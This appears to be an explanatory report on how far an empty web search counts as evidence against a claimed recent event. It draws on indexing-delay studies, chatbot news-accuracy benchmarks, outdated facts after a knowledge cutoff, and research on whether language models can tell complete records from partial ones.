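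Averaging detection rates can also make repeated empty searches look like stronger evidence than they are. Suppose a search tool finds 90% of resignations at large companies and 10% at small ones, and users ask about both equally often. Its average detection rate is 50%, so two independent empty searches seem to lower the probability of a claimed resignation from 50% to 20%. The correct figure is 29%, because the resignations that the tool misses twice are mostly at small companies, where it rarely finds them. *On site occupancy models with heterogeneity* (2022) proves a similar result for wildlife surveys, where ecologists who ignore differences in how easy animals are to detect will underestimate how often a species is present.

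A better way to gain evidence is to look in different places. *GroundEval* (2026), a test for AI agents, includes questions such as whether anyone wrote a postmortem after a particular incident. When the correct answer is "no", an agent passes only if it also checked the places where the document should be. The test is designed to catch agents that assume a document doesn't exist after one empty result.

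### When a search finds a report

The model has so far left out f, the chance that a search returns a report of an event that didn't happen. With f included, finding a report multiplies the odds by d / f. If f is 2%, a report of the head of state's death found after one hour multiplies the odds by about 13 and raises the claim's probability from 50% to 93%. A report found after two days raises it to 98%. This f barely changes the effect of an empty search, which leaves the probability at 43% after one hour and still at 11% after two days.

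A report found in the first hour may not be enough to confirm a surprising claim. If the death was 1% likely beforehand, a report after one hour raises that probability to 12%. The system needs a source that makes fewer mistakes. If it counts only outlets that would publish such a false report once in 10,000 cases, and d stays the same, the report raises the probability to 96%.

Estimating f from random false claims would be a mistake, because users don't choose claims at random. Someone who asks whether an actor has died may be asking because a fake article says so, and the search may well return that article. False reports are therefore more common for the false claims that users bring to a chatbot than for false claims that a researcher invented. False reports may also be more common in the first hour, before anyone has published a correction, which is when true reports are hardest to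 find.

### What the user's word is worth

The starting figure of 50% should reflect both how often such events happen and the fact that a user says this one did. Suppose that, before anyone mentions it, the chance that a particular leader has died this week is 1 in 1,000, and that a user is 200 times more likely to report the death if it happened than if it didn't. Multiplying the odds by 200 raises the probability to about 17%. An empty search would lower that to 13% after one hour or 2.5% after two days.

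The system should raise the probability more for a user who says "I'm watching the funeral on television" than for one who vaguely remembers a headline, and less for a user who is probably testing the chatbot. It should count the testimony only once. If the 50% estimate already includes the user's testimony, the system shouldn't raise it again because the user sounds sure. If the user's only source is the article that the search then finds, the testimony and the article are one piece of evidence.

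Leaving out the starting probability causes a mistake that Wintle and colleagues call the inverse fallacy. In their example, if a species is present at a site, six surveys will all miss it 1.6% of the time. The fallacy is to read this as a 1.6% chance that the species is there after six empty surveys. That chance also depends on how common the species is. It is 0.5% if the species lives at one in four similar sites, and 4.6% if it lives at three in four.

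Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, reverse the calculation to find how good a search has to be. A manager who is 90% sure that a pest is gone and wants to be 95% sure needs a search with a 53% chance of detecting any survivors. Being 99% sure requires a 91% chance. To lower the probability of a news claim from 50% to 5%, an empty search would need a detection probability of about 95%. A single search in the head-of-state example can't reach this, because c × r is only 0.88 even when the index is fully up to date. Someone who wanted that much confidence would have to wait for the index to catch up and also run a second, different search.

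### Facts that change silently

A model's information can be out of date even when nobody has claimed that anything changed. For example, if a user asks for help inviting mayors to a summit, the model's training data may list mayors who have since left office. With no reported event to check, the model has to estimate how likely that is.

If people leave an office at a constant rate and serve four years on average, the probability that the office has changed hands within t years is 1 − exp(−t/4). That is about 12% after six months, 31% after 18 months and 53% after three years. A model used 18 months after its knowledge cutoff should therefore allow for nearly a third of the office-holders listed as current in its training data having left, even though the data contains no news of their departure.

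The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for this calculation. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six language models about heads of government, coaches, company chairs and owners. They tested whether existing methods for measuring a model's uncertainty, or predicting whether its answer is correct, could pick out the facts that had changed since training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these methods scored between 0.49 and 0.57. A detector that the researchers trained on the models' internal activity, using facts known to have changed, scored between 0.83 and 0.95. It is unclear what this detector picks up, since the models had never seen news of the changes.

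Search can correct a model's outdated memory only if the model uses it to check. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models with web search by asking for recommendations in cases where a recent death or departure had made an otherwise good answer wrong. One request was for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book. Tony Hoare, an obvious choice, had died on 5 March 2026. When asked directly whether such people were still alive, the models nearly always answered correctly, at least when set to reason at length. When the request only implied that question, accuracy dropped by a median of 27.5 percentage points with the companies' own search tools. The drop was 15 points for people who had left office.

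The researchers also ran the models with a shared search tool that recorded every query. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and settings, at least three-quarters of the failures on deaths occurred when the model had run no search that could have revealed the death. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check office-holders more often because offices change hands routinely. They recommend weighing how likely a fact is to have changed against how much the answer depends on it. Small individual chances can add up, so if ten elderly candidates each have a 5% chance of having died since the cutoff, the chance that at least one has died is about 40%.

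Constant rates are only a rough guide. The chance that a US president has left office is low for most of a term and jumps on inauguration day, so a model that uses the election calendar can do much better than the formula. Other facts are less likely to change the longer they have lasted. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, studied how long information lasted in 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patient records. In almost every group of facts, the older ones were less likely to be replaced. One reason may be that the facts that last a long time are mostly the stable ones.

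The chance that someone has left office since the cutoff can depend heavily on how long they had already served. Suppose tenures still average four years but follow the kind of curve Karhade fitted, with a strong tendency for long tenures to continue (a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 0.5). Someone who had just taken office at the cutoff would have a 58% chance of leaving within 18 months, while someone who had already served eight years would have a 16% chance. The constant-rate formula gives 31% for both.

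Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, proposed having models predict how long each fact would stay true, and found that this helped identify the answers that needed a fresh source.

### Where the model fails

The model's biggest practical weakness is that people rarely know F(t). Other fields have spent decades estimating delays like this. Insurers have to set money aside for accidents that have happened but that customers haven't yet reported. Public health agencies estimate how many people fell ill last week from the cases doctors have reported. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (Verbelen, Antonio and colleagues, 2019) reviews the methods that both use. In the simplest case, if an agency has received 40 reports for last week and half of all cases are normally reported within a week, the true number is probably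 about 80.

These methods need records of how long past reports took, and those delays vary from place to place. In Rio de Janeiro, health services reported fewer than half of dengue cases within one week and fewer than three-quarters within four, according to *A modelling approach for correcting reporting delays in disease surveillance data* (Bastos, Economou and colleagues, 2017). In Thailand, half of dengue cases reached the national database within six weeks and three-quarters within ten, according to *Infrastructure and methods for real-time predictions of the 2014 dengue fever season* (2015). The Thai delays are longer partly because they are counted from the first symptoms, but reports there also passed through district and provincial offices first. News delays may vary in the same way, so a value of F measured on American politics could be badly wrong for a flood in rural Pakistan.

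Measuring delays too soon also makes them look too short. Epidemiologists call this right truncation, and *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) warns that ignoring it can lead researchers to underestimate the average delay. Suppose that, of 100 real events, 30 appear in an index within one hour, 60 within six hours and nearly all within two days. A researcher who checks after six hours and studies only the events that have appeared will find that half of them took less than an hour. This error would make the system too likely to deny recent events. With an F of 0.5 instead of the true 0.3, an empty search would lower the probability of the head-of-state claim to 36%, when it should be 42%.

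The time t may be uncertain too. If a user says only that the leader "has died", the death could have happened an hour ago or two days ago. If both are equally likely, the average detection probability is about 0.57, and the claim has a 30% probability of being true after a search finds nothing.

Censorship and secrecy lower c, sometimes for the events that would otherwise get the most coverage. If a government can suppress most news of a massacre, c might be 0.3 instead of 0.98. Two days of silence would lower the claim's probability only to 42%, the same as one hour of silence in the example of the head of state in an open country. A system that took c from similar events elsewhere would treat silence caused by censorship as strong evidence that nothing had happened.

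Embargoes, under which journalists agree to hold a story until a set time, delay coverage more than they reduce it. If a company briefs reporters on a merger under an embargo until 7 am, finding nothing at 6:59 is almost no evidence against the merger, but dozens of articles may be available by 8 am. A smooth curve for F(t) would not capture that jump, so a system that knows about the embargo should count the hours from when it lifts, not from when the companies signed the deal.

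## How long does an event take to become findable by search?

News of a major event usually reaches the web within minutes. No published study seems to have timed how long AI search tools then take to find such news. Researchers have timed the tools on posts they planted themselves, and the delays ranged from under an hour to more than five days. Others have quizzed chatbots about the day's news, which shows how much the tools can find within about a day.

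### The first reports

Wikipedia is convenient for measuring how fast news spreads because it records the time of every edit. In February 2013, the Vatican announced Pope Benedict XVI's resignation at 10:57:47. *Wikipedia as a Time Machine* (Whiting, Jose and Alonso, 2014) reports that someone edited the English Wikipedia article at 10:58, a minute before Reuters posted the news on Twitter. The first edit to the French article came at 11:00.

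Without an official announcement, confirmation can take longer. The first report of the singer Whitney Houston's death was a tweet posted at 00:15 UTC on 12 February 2012 by the niece of a hotel worker who had found her. The Associated Press (AP) confirmed the death at 00:57, and Wikipedia included it at 01:01. In the 42 minutes before the AP's confirmation, a system that relied only on established news agencies could easily have found nothing about her death.

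Estimates of the average delay vary with what researchers measure. *Bieber no more*, by Osborne, Petrović and colleagues, compared bursts of tweets in the summer of 2011 with jumps in Wikipedia page views. The two matched best when Wikipedia was assumed to run two hours behind, though only slightly better than at one hour or three. Page views reflect the activity of readers rather than editors. Another estimate, cited by Whiting and colleagues, uses the edits themselves and puts the delay within 30 minutes. Wikipedia could even be ahead of news sites. *WikiPulse*, by Futterer, Packmohr and colleagues (2013), reports that entertainment and sports news had appeared there about two hours before it reached CNN and Reuters online. Twitter was faster but much less reliable, since about 80% of the apparent events that Osborne and colleagues' software detected there were spurious.

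Wikipedia has been much slower to create pages about people and organisations in the news than about events. *How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?* (Fetahu, Anand and Anand, 2015) compared Wikipedia's history with *New York Times* articles from 2001 to 2007. About 57% of the people, places, organisations and other subjects in the study got a page more than a year after the newspaper first mentioned them. Much of this delay was because Wikipedia was new and still catching up, and a mention in a newspaper doesn't always merit a page. After the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake, by contrast, the Japanese Wikipedia had a page within six minutes and the English one within an hour.

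A search for an event can succeed days before a search for someone involved in it. Wikipedia had an article on the *Charlie Hebdo* shooting on the day of the attack, 7 January 2015, but the page for Corinne Rey, a cartoonist mentioned in that article, appeared five days later.

### From publication to an AI search result

A search index can include a page but hold a version from before the event. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) estimated how common this might be by fetching the top search results for about 8,000 queries, then fetching them again at intervals of up to seven days. Half of the pages on fast-moving topics had changed within about three hours, while for slow-moving topics this took 16 days. Not every change affects the answer to a question, but an index that revisits a politician's biography or a live news page once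 a day will often hold an old version.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) timed how long new articles took to appear in ten AI search services (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI search and six Chinese services). In April 2026, the researchers published 27 articles on nine sites that these services often cited, such as Medium and YouTube. A third of the articles described a concept the researchers had invented, so a later mention of it could not have come from anyone else's pages. The rest covered an invented product and an existing topic of debate. The researchers then asked each service about all three topics every day for 15 days.

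Eight of the ten services cited the articles about the invented concept within a week. The Chinese chatbot Doubao cited them on the first day, ChatGPT's citations built up over days three to five, and the slowest service took more than five days. Qwen, another Chinese chatbot, never cited them, though it cited the articles on both other topics on the first day. It could evidently index a new post within a day, so slow indexing doesn't obviously explain why it missed these.

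A service that had found an article once did not always find it again. From the day a service first cited the invented concept, only 63% of its answers about the concept cited the researchers' articles. This suggests that r, the chance that a search returns an indexed report and the model reads it, is roughly 0.6. The true figure may be higher, because a model can read a page without citing it.

The choice of website made a large difference. In all five paired comparisons, articles on sites that the services often cited appeared before matching articles on sites that they rarely or never cited. Forty posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week. Visibility also mattered in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026). Google indexed the more visible test pages within 48 hours, but AI companies' crawlers took ten days to arrive, and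 the least visible pages never surfaced.

The delay can also be very short. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing company $14 to publicise another invented topic, and one AI search service cited the company's posts within an hour. The main experiment could not have measured a delay of minutes or hours because the researchers asked their questions only once a day. News from a large outlet probably appears at least as quickly as the company's posts did, since crawlers are likely to visit its site more often. But a report of a real event may have to outrank years of older articles about the same person or place, while the posts about an invented topic had no competition.

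Search tools are also slow to drop deleted pages. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after day 11, but Doubao was still citing the ones about the invented concept on day 15. A hoax could therefore keep appearing in answers for days after its publisher withdraws it.

The age of the pages that a service cites is a poor measure of its retrieval lag, because an older page is often a good source. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that cited pages had a median age of 18 days for highly time-sensitive questions and 101 days for the least time-sensitive ones. The indexes were not necessarily 18 days behind, but pages that predate last week's events are common in the results even when the question calls for recent information.

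### How much of the day's news can chatbots find?

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on fresh news from 9 to 22 February 2026 in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Each day, they collected the top 15 articles from each of six regional BBC services: US & Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then used these articles to write 25 questions per service each day, 2,100 in total. Each question was about a specific detail, such as which city had hosted a round of peace talks, and had five possible answers. All the chatbots had knowledge cutoffs before the test began. They answered with their own search tools switched on, typically within 24 hours of the article's publication.

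On a subset of questions, the researchers also changed a detail to make the question's premise false. The table shows both sets of results.

| Model | Accuracy on all 2,100 questions | Accuracy with a false premise | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
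| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Four of the six models got more than 90% of the ordinary questions right, so by early 2026 search tools could usually find well-reported news within a day. The researchers included GPT-4o mini, an older, smaller model, for comparison. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a slight advantage because it wrote the questions.

To measure how much of this accuracy came from search, Suzgun and colleagues turned search off for the US and Canada questions. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. This was still above the 20% expected from random guessing, because many questions concerned new developments in familiar stories, so the models could often infer the answer from their training data.

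Comparing a model's errors with and without search gives a rough idea of how often search supplied an answer that the model lacked. Out of 25 questions a day, Grok 4 got an average of 12.2 wrong without search and 0.8 wrong with it, so search eliminated about 93% of its errors. Search eliminated about three-quarters of GPT-5's errors, but fewer than two in five on the Hindi questions, where it raised the model's score from about 60% to about 75%.

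If those shares were detection probabilities, a GPT-5 search that found nothing would lower the probability of a claim from 50% to about 20% for North American news, but only to about 38% for Hindi news. The true detection probabilities are probably higher, because it is easier to find out that an event happened than to find one detail of it.

Multiple-choice questions also overstate how accurate the models would be in ordinary use. On 6 April 2026, the researchers asked the models that day's 150 questions (100 for Gemini 3 Pro) both with and without the answer options. Average accuracy was 87% with the options and 70–71% without them, according to three AI graders. The drop ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini.

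### The gap in Hindi

Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other five services. The models wrote fluent Hindi and reasoned well in it, but their searches often returned English pages on the same subject that gave different details. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors were Indian, models answered from English-language sources, which gave 10–12%, instead of the BBC's Hindi article, which gave 7%. The models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet for Hindi questions.

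Poor indexing of Hindi pages is a plausible cause of the gap, but the test can't separate it from other causes. The BBC's Hindi service carried more local, transport and education stories, and the models did worse on these in every language. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the results. When Suzgun and colleagues compared stories on the same topic, the gap shrank but did not disappear. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish scored within 2.4 points of English, so the problem didn't affect every non-English language.

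### Wrong sources and false premises

Suzgun and colleagues used three AI models to sort all 1,497 errors by cause. The search had returned nothing useful in 38.8% of them and a source on the right topic with different details in another 32.7%, so retrieval problems caused 71.5% of the errors. Only 3.3% came from misreading the correct source. These shares are approximate, because all three AI judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, and because the model's own poorly worded queries may have caused some of the bad results.

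A search to check a claim can miss the relevant report and still return other articles. If a user asks about a minister who resigned this morning, and the search returns an article from last month in which the minister promised to stay, the model may take that article as evidence against the resignation.

A similar article can also lead a model to accept a false claim. The false-premise test used US and Canada questions from four of the days, 100 for each of four models. In one case, the BBC had reported an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question attributed the estimate to the Heritage Foundation and still offered 53% as an option. The right option was evidently "Insufficient information to answer".

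The four models scored 88–96% on ordinary questions from the same days, but only 19–70% on questions with false premises. GPT-5 did barely better than chance on the false-premise questions and accepted the premise 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed 78% of the false premises but scored only 46%, so it often chose a wrong answer even after noticing the problem.

The researchers designed these questions to mislead, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users would get a wrong answer. They do show that models with high accuracy on the day's news can still be much less accurate when the user has a detail wrong. The test also used only real events, so it didn't measure what the models would do if a user asked about an event that never happened and the search found nothing.

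### Why the BBC is a favourable case

The BBC is one of the world's largest news organisations, and search engines index it well. Suzgun and colleagues expect chatbots to do worse on less prominent outlets. Every question in their study also came from a published article, so the study excluded failures that happen because nobody reported the event. The chance that someone has reported a random event in a small town might be close to zero.

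The BBC is a difficult source in one respect, because it restricts AI crawlers. Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to visit, and the BBC has threatened legal action against Perplexity for using its content without permission. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini in none. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that Grok cited the BBC more often because it complies less strictly with such restrictions, not because its search tool is better. They also cite an analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, which found the BBC absent from ChatGPT's answers about UK news.

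Despite blocking, Claude still answered 90% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 85%, because other outlets had usually published the same facts. Blocking would matter much more for a story that only one newspaper has. If that newspaper blocks a company's crawler and nobody else repeats the story, a search tool that respects the block can't read the report, however long the user waits. The comparison between models doesn't measure the effect of blocking, because the models differ in many other ways.

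### How a search misses a report that exists

AI systems that can search the web sometimes answer without doing so. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary Google search with five AI search systems on Google's 100 top trending searches of 15 September 2025, all run that same day. One of the AI systems was OpenAI's GPT-4o with an optional search tool, so it could answer without searching. Another was a version of GPT-4o that always searched. On a measure of how many relevant concepts an answer covered, the version that always searched scored 72%, ordinary Google results scored 67%, and GPT-4o with optional search scored 51%.

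The version with optional search did worst on fast-moving topics. When asked how the British boxer Ricky Hatton died, it answered that he was alive, although his death was in the news. The same system had correctly named the capitals of 249 countries and territories without searching. Skipping search saves time and money on facts that don't change, but the model has to identify which facts those are.

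Up to 27% of a system's answers to "yes", "no" or "neither" questions also changed when the researchers asked again five minutes later. Two people who ask about the same event minutes apart may therefore get opposite answers, even if no new report has appeared in between.

When a system does search, it may search too little or in the wrong place. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) built *LIVENEWSBENCH* to test AI agents on news that the agents could not have memorised. The researchers used AI to write questions about events from November and December 2025, and a person checked 200 of them. Each question required information from more than one article, and the researchers had found an average of 5.3 articles per event. Thirteen models used the same search engine, and each could run up to five searches and open up to five pages per question.

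The scores ranged from 11% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to 84.5% for DeepSeek V3.2. When the researchers retested nine models without internet access, the models scored between 3.5% and 21.5%. Some of their correct answers were guesses; for example, several guessed that the CIA had attacked a dock in Venezuela, based on the agency's long history of covert operations abroad.

Most of these events were probably weeks old by the time of the test, and several outlets had covered each of them, so waiting longer would have done little to help a model that scored 50%. Some of the failures came from errors in using the search tool. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model that scored 48%, wrote its search commands in the wrong format on 44% of the questions.

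The search tool mattered as much as the model. GPT-5.2 scored 74% with the researchers' tool and 90% with OpenAI's own, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with the researchers' tool and 40% with Anthropic's. Zhang and colleagues could not explain the differences, because the companies disclose little about how their tools work. More searches usually helped, up to a point. Claude's score rose from 53.5% with one search to 82% with five, but fell to 67% with seven.

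### Listed but never opened

A search can also list the right page without the model opening it. Search results include snippets, short extracts that may be out of date or omit the relevant sentence. In August 2026, Walters, Chen and Toni asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal (*Retrieved but Not Read*, 2026). The model ran one search of PayPal's own website, got 18 results and opened none of them. It replied that he was and cited an old article. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, five months earlier.

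This was one of 225 facts in the study that had changed after 16 February 2026, including footballers' clubs, company finances and drug labels. When Luna searched with OpenAI's search tool, it opened no page in 54% of cases. It still got 93.5% of simple open questions right, so search snippets are often good enough.

Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six configurations of openly available models the same ten search results for each question, always including a page with the current answer. The share of cases in which a model opened none of the results ranged from 2.6% to 76%. When the models relied on snippets alone, 6.4% of their answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. On sports questions, the openly available models gave out-of-date answers 20.2% of the time when they relied on snippets alone and 2.1% of the time when they opened a page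 and cited it.

The models themselves may account for part of that difference, since the two least accurate configurations were among the three that opened the fewest pages. A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that reading the page helps. When Google's Gemma 4 31B had to find the right page among the search results, it endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport, all without opening a page. When the researchers put the page directly into its input, it endorsed none.

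Reading the page didn't always solve the problem. Qwen3-8B, a small model, endorsed 16 of 49 outdated claims when it had to find the page and 8 of 49 when it was given the page. In a related test about footballers' clubs, Walters and colleagues examined the model's internal activity when it failed in this way. They found that the new club ranked above the old one partway through processing, but the old club ranked higher in the final layers.

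### Which events appear within hours, and which never do?

No study gives a delay for each kind of event, so the delays in this table are estimates based on the evidence above. The last column shows how strongly a search that finds nothing should count against a claim one day after the alleged event, if the system actually searched.

| Kind of event | When search can probably find it | Weight of an empty search after one day |
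|---|---|---|
| Death of a world leader, major disaster or other event that many outlets cover | Within hours, sometimes minutes | Strong |
| Ordinary national news in a well-indexed language | Within a day | Fairly strong |
| New chief executive or footballer's transfer | Often within a day, but older pages may crowd it out for months | Moderate |
| Local news in a language that search tools handle poorly | From a day to never | Weak |
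| Announcement on a small or new website | From days to weeks, or never | Very weak |
| Event that nobody reports publicly, or that only a blocked site reports | Never | None |

The first row has the best support. Wikipedia and news agencies typically report such events within minutes, and two chatbots did not deny Maduro's capture less than five hours after it was announced. The estimate of weeks in the fifth row is more speculative, because Liu and colleagues stopped after 15 days and could not tell whether the missing posts turned up later.

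An event can also move from one row to another. A councillor's resignation might be impossible to find for a month, then appear in search results within an hour of a national newspaper reporting it. For a local story, asking which outlets would have covered it by now is therefore more useful than asking how many days have passed.

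## Can language models tell a complete record from a partial one?

An empty search counts strongly against a claim only if the search covered the places where a report would be. A model therefore has to judge how complete its evidence is, sometimes from a clue as small as whether a page is an "index" or a "digest". In the most direct test so far, three small language models often misjudged this, mostly by treating partial records as complete.

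### Closed and open worlds

Database designers faced the same problem in the 1970s. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) described two ways to treat a fact that a database neither contains nor implies. The closed-world assumption treats it as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. An airline's database lists all of its flights, so if it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a user can safely conclude that flight 103 doesn't fly that route.

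The closed-world assumption saves a lot of data entry. In one of Reiter's examples, a database covers four teachers and three students, and lists the four cases in which a teacher teaches a student. If someone asks who doesn't teach student B, the sensible answer is the two teachers with no entry for B. Under the open-world assumption, the query returns nobody, because a fact missing from the database may still be true. To get the sensible answer, someone would have to enter the eight negative facts too. In most real databases, the negative facts would far outnumber the positive ones.

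However, the closed-world assumption, as Reiter puts it, "presumes total knowledge" of the subject, and it can produce contradictions. Suppose a database records that one of two ministers has resigned, but not which one. Nothing in the database proves that the first minister resigned, so the assumption implies that the first minister didn't. The same reasoning applies to the second minister. The database then implies both that one of them resigned and that neither did.

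The open-world assumption avoids this mistake but is extremely cautious. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a guide to building knowledge bases (large collections of facts), explains it with the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Even if a knowledge base contains 500 songs by Bob Dylan, it has to answer "maybe" when asked whether he wrote the national anthem of Vanuatu, unless it lists another composer. In the earlier Bayesian result, the closed-world assumption amounts to setting the detection probability at 100% for every fact, while the open-world assumption gives an empty result no weight.

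Later research looked for something in between. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, survey methods that treat some parts of a knowledge base as complete and the rest as open. The simplest is a completeness assertion, a note that a particular list has nothing missing. If a knowledge base names eight students of Marie Curie and a note marks the list as complete, the system can conclude that she did not advise Louis de Broglie. Her list of awards may have no such note, so a missing prize proves nothing. (In the survey's example, her Nobel Prize in Chemistry is in fact missing.)

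When nobody has noted whether a list is complete, software can look for signs that it is. If an article mentions that 218 people have won the Nobel Prize in Physics and the knowledge base lists 218, the list is probably complete. Other signs are that the list has stopped growing, that its subject is famous, or that it has at least one entry. One method that combined such signs scored 90–100% on nine of the ten kinds of fact tested, using a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, but it did worse on spouses.

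Some of these signs are misleading for recent events. A list may have stopped growing because it is complete or because nobody has updated it. A country has only one prime minister at a time, so a page that names the previous one still looks complete after a successor takes office. Counts are more useful. If an article calls someone the third minister to resign this month and the system has found only two resignations, the system can infer that one is missing.

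### Why web search is an open world

A list of search results is almost never a complete record of what happened, because the search tool returns only a few pages from an incomplete index. Razniewski and colleagues give similar reasons why knowledge bases built from the web are incomplete, including that the sources have gaps and that automated tools can't reach some pages.

A search can still return a page that is complete for some purpose. If a person's name is missing from Parliament's official list of its members on 1 June, that would justify answering that the person was not a member that day. The model has to distinguish this complete list from the nine news articles returned with it, and must not use the list to rule out membership on 2 June.

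Researchers could also estimate how much an index covers. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking some, releasing them and checking what share of the next catch has marks. Razniewski and colleagues describe adaptations of this method for knowledge bases. For search, researchers could take 100 events that one search engine found and check how many a second engine also finds. If the second engine finds 80, its coverage is about 80%, or less if both engines are better at finding prominent stories.

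### One question, three records

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can make these distinctions. Its benchmark, CROWN-QA, includes the question of whether any paper in any track of a fictional conference, MLConf 2024, had the phrase "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model sees the same list of titles each time, none of which contains the phrase, and only the description of the list's source changes.

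| Source of the titles | What it covers | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search | Some papers from all tracks | Unknown |
| Official index of the whole conference | Every paper from all tracks | Certified-Negative |
| Official index of the main track | Every paper from one track | Unknown |

"Certified-Negative" means the evidence justifies answering "no", which requires a complete record that covers everything the question asks about. The main-track index doesn't meet this standard because a paper with the phrase might have appeared in another track.

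A model can make two kinds of mistake on this test. Over-closure is concluding "no" from a record that is incomplete for the question asked. Under-closure is answering "unknown" when the record is complete and justifies "no". A model that always answers "unknown" avoids all over-closure but answers wrongly whenever the record is complete.

The main part of the benchmark has 2,500 pairs of synthetic examples about academic records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal rules and catalogues such as conference proceedings. Both examples in a pair have the same question and the same facts, but one record is complete for the question and the other isn't. In half of the pairs, the inadequate record is partial. In the other half, it is complete but for the wrong scope, like the main-track index. Min and colleagues also varied how the examples convey completeness:

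- **Explicit:** the text uses words such as "this is the complete list".
- **Paraphrased:** it uses a phrase such as "the official registry of all" the items.
- **Implicit:** it only names a type of source, such as a "master index" or a "highlights digest".
- **Adversarial:** it prominently mentions a complete source, but this doesn't make the displayed evidence complete.

The study tested Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B with seven prompts. The simplest asked for a label without explaining the rule. Others stated the rule, then asked for step-by-step reasoning, told the model to answer "unknown" when unsure, or had it review its first answer. The last two had the model fill in a form with the scope of the question, the coverage of the evidence, and whether the evidence was complete for the question. Each table entry gives the over-closure rate, then the under-closure rate.

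| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule and reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule and "unknown" if unsure | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule and second look | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
| Form | 20% / 14% | 13% / 11% | 56% / 2% |
| Form and reasoning | 25% / 4% | 18% / 7% | 40% / 2% |

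With no rule, all three models were more likely to answer "no" without justification than to miss a justified "no". Qwen got both examples right in 43% of pairs, Haiku in 48% and Gemma in 23%. Tossing a coin for each example would get both right in 25% of pairs.

Prompts that reduced one type of error often increased the other. When Min and colleagues told Qwen to answer "unknown" if unsure, its over-closure rate halved but its under-closure rate more than doubled. A second look moved Qwen further in the same direction but made Gemma over-close more often. Min and colleagues conclude that prompting redistributes errors instead of removing them, which is a little too pessimistic about the totals. Adding reasoning to the rule raised the share of pairs each model got entirely right, from 60% to 68% for Qwen, 67% to 80% for Haiku and 51% to 71% for Gemma. However, adding reasoning helped little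 on the examples that most resemble web search.

### Mistaking a digest for an index

The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source whether a record was complete. In one pair of questions, they had to say whether the fictional MLConf 2025 published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, given three other titles. In one version the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, and in the other from the "highlights digest". A digest leaves papers out, so the correct answer for that version is "unknown".

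With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models got both examples right in 95–100% of the pairs that contrasted explicitly complete records with partial ones, but in only 6–15% of the implicit pairs. In the implicit pairs, they labelled 92–99% of the complete records correctly but only 7–22% of the partial ones, because they usually answered "no" for the partial records too. With the rule alone, Gemma answered "no" to every example of this kind.

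The benchmark's labels are open to some dispute. Min and colleagues used four phrases for partial sources: "activity feed", "update bulletin", "highlights digest" and "briefing summary". An activity feed could conceivably list everything, and they do not report how often people would agree with their labels. But "highlights digest" clearly suggests a selection, and the models did about as badly on it as on the others. Under the four main prompts, no model labelled more than 32% of the digest examples correctly.

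This weakness matters for news because most search results are more like a feed, a bulletin or a summary than a master index. A model that sees no resignation in ten headlines about a government may make the same mistake and conclude that no one has resigned.

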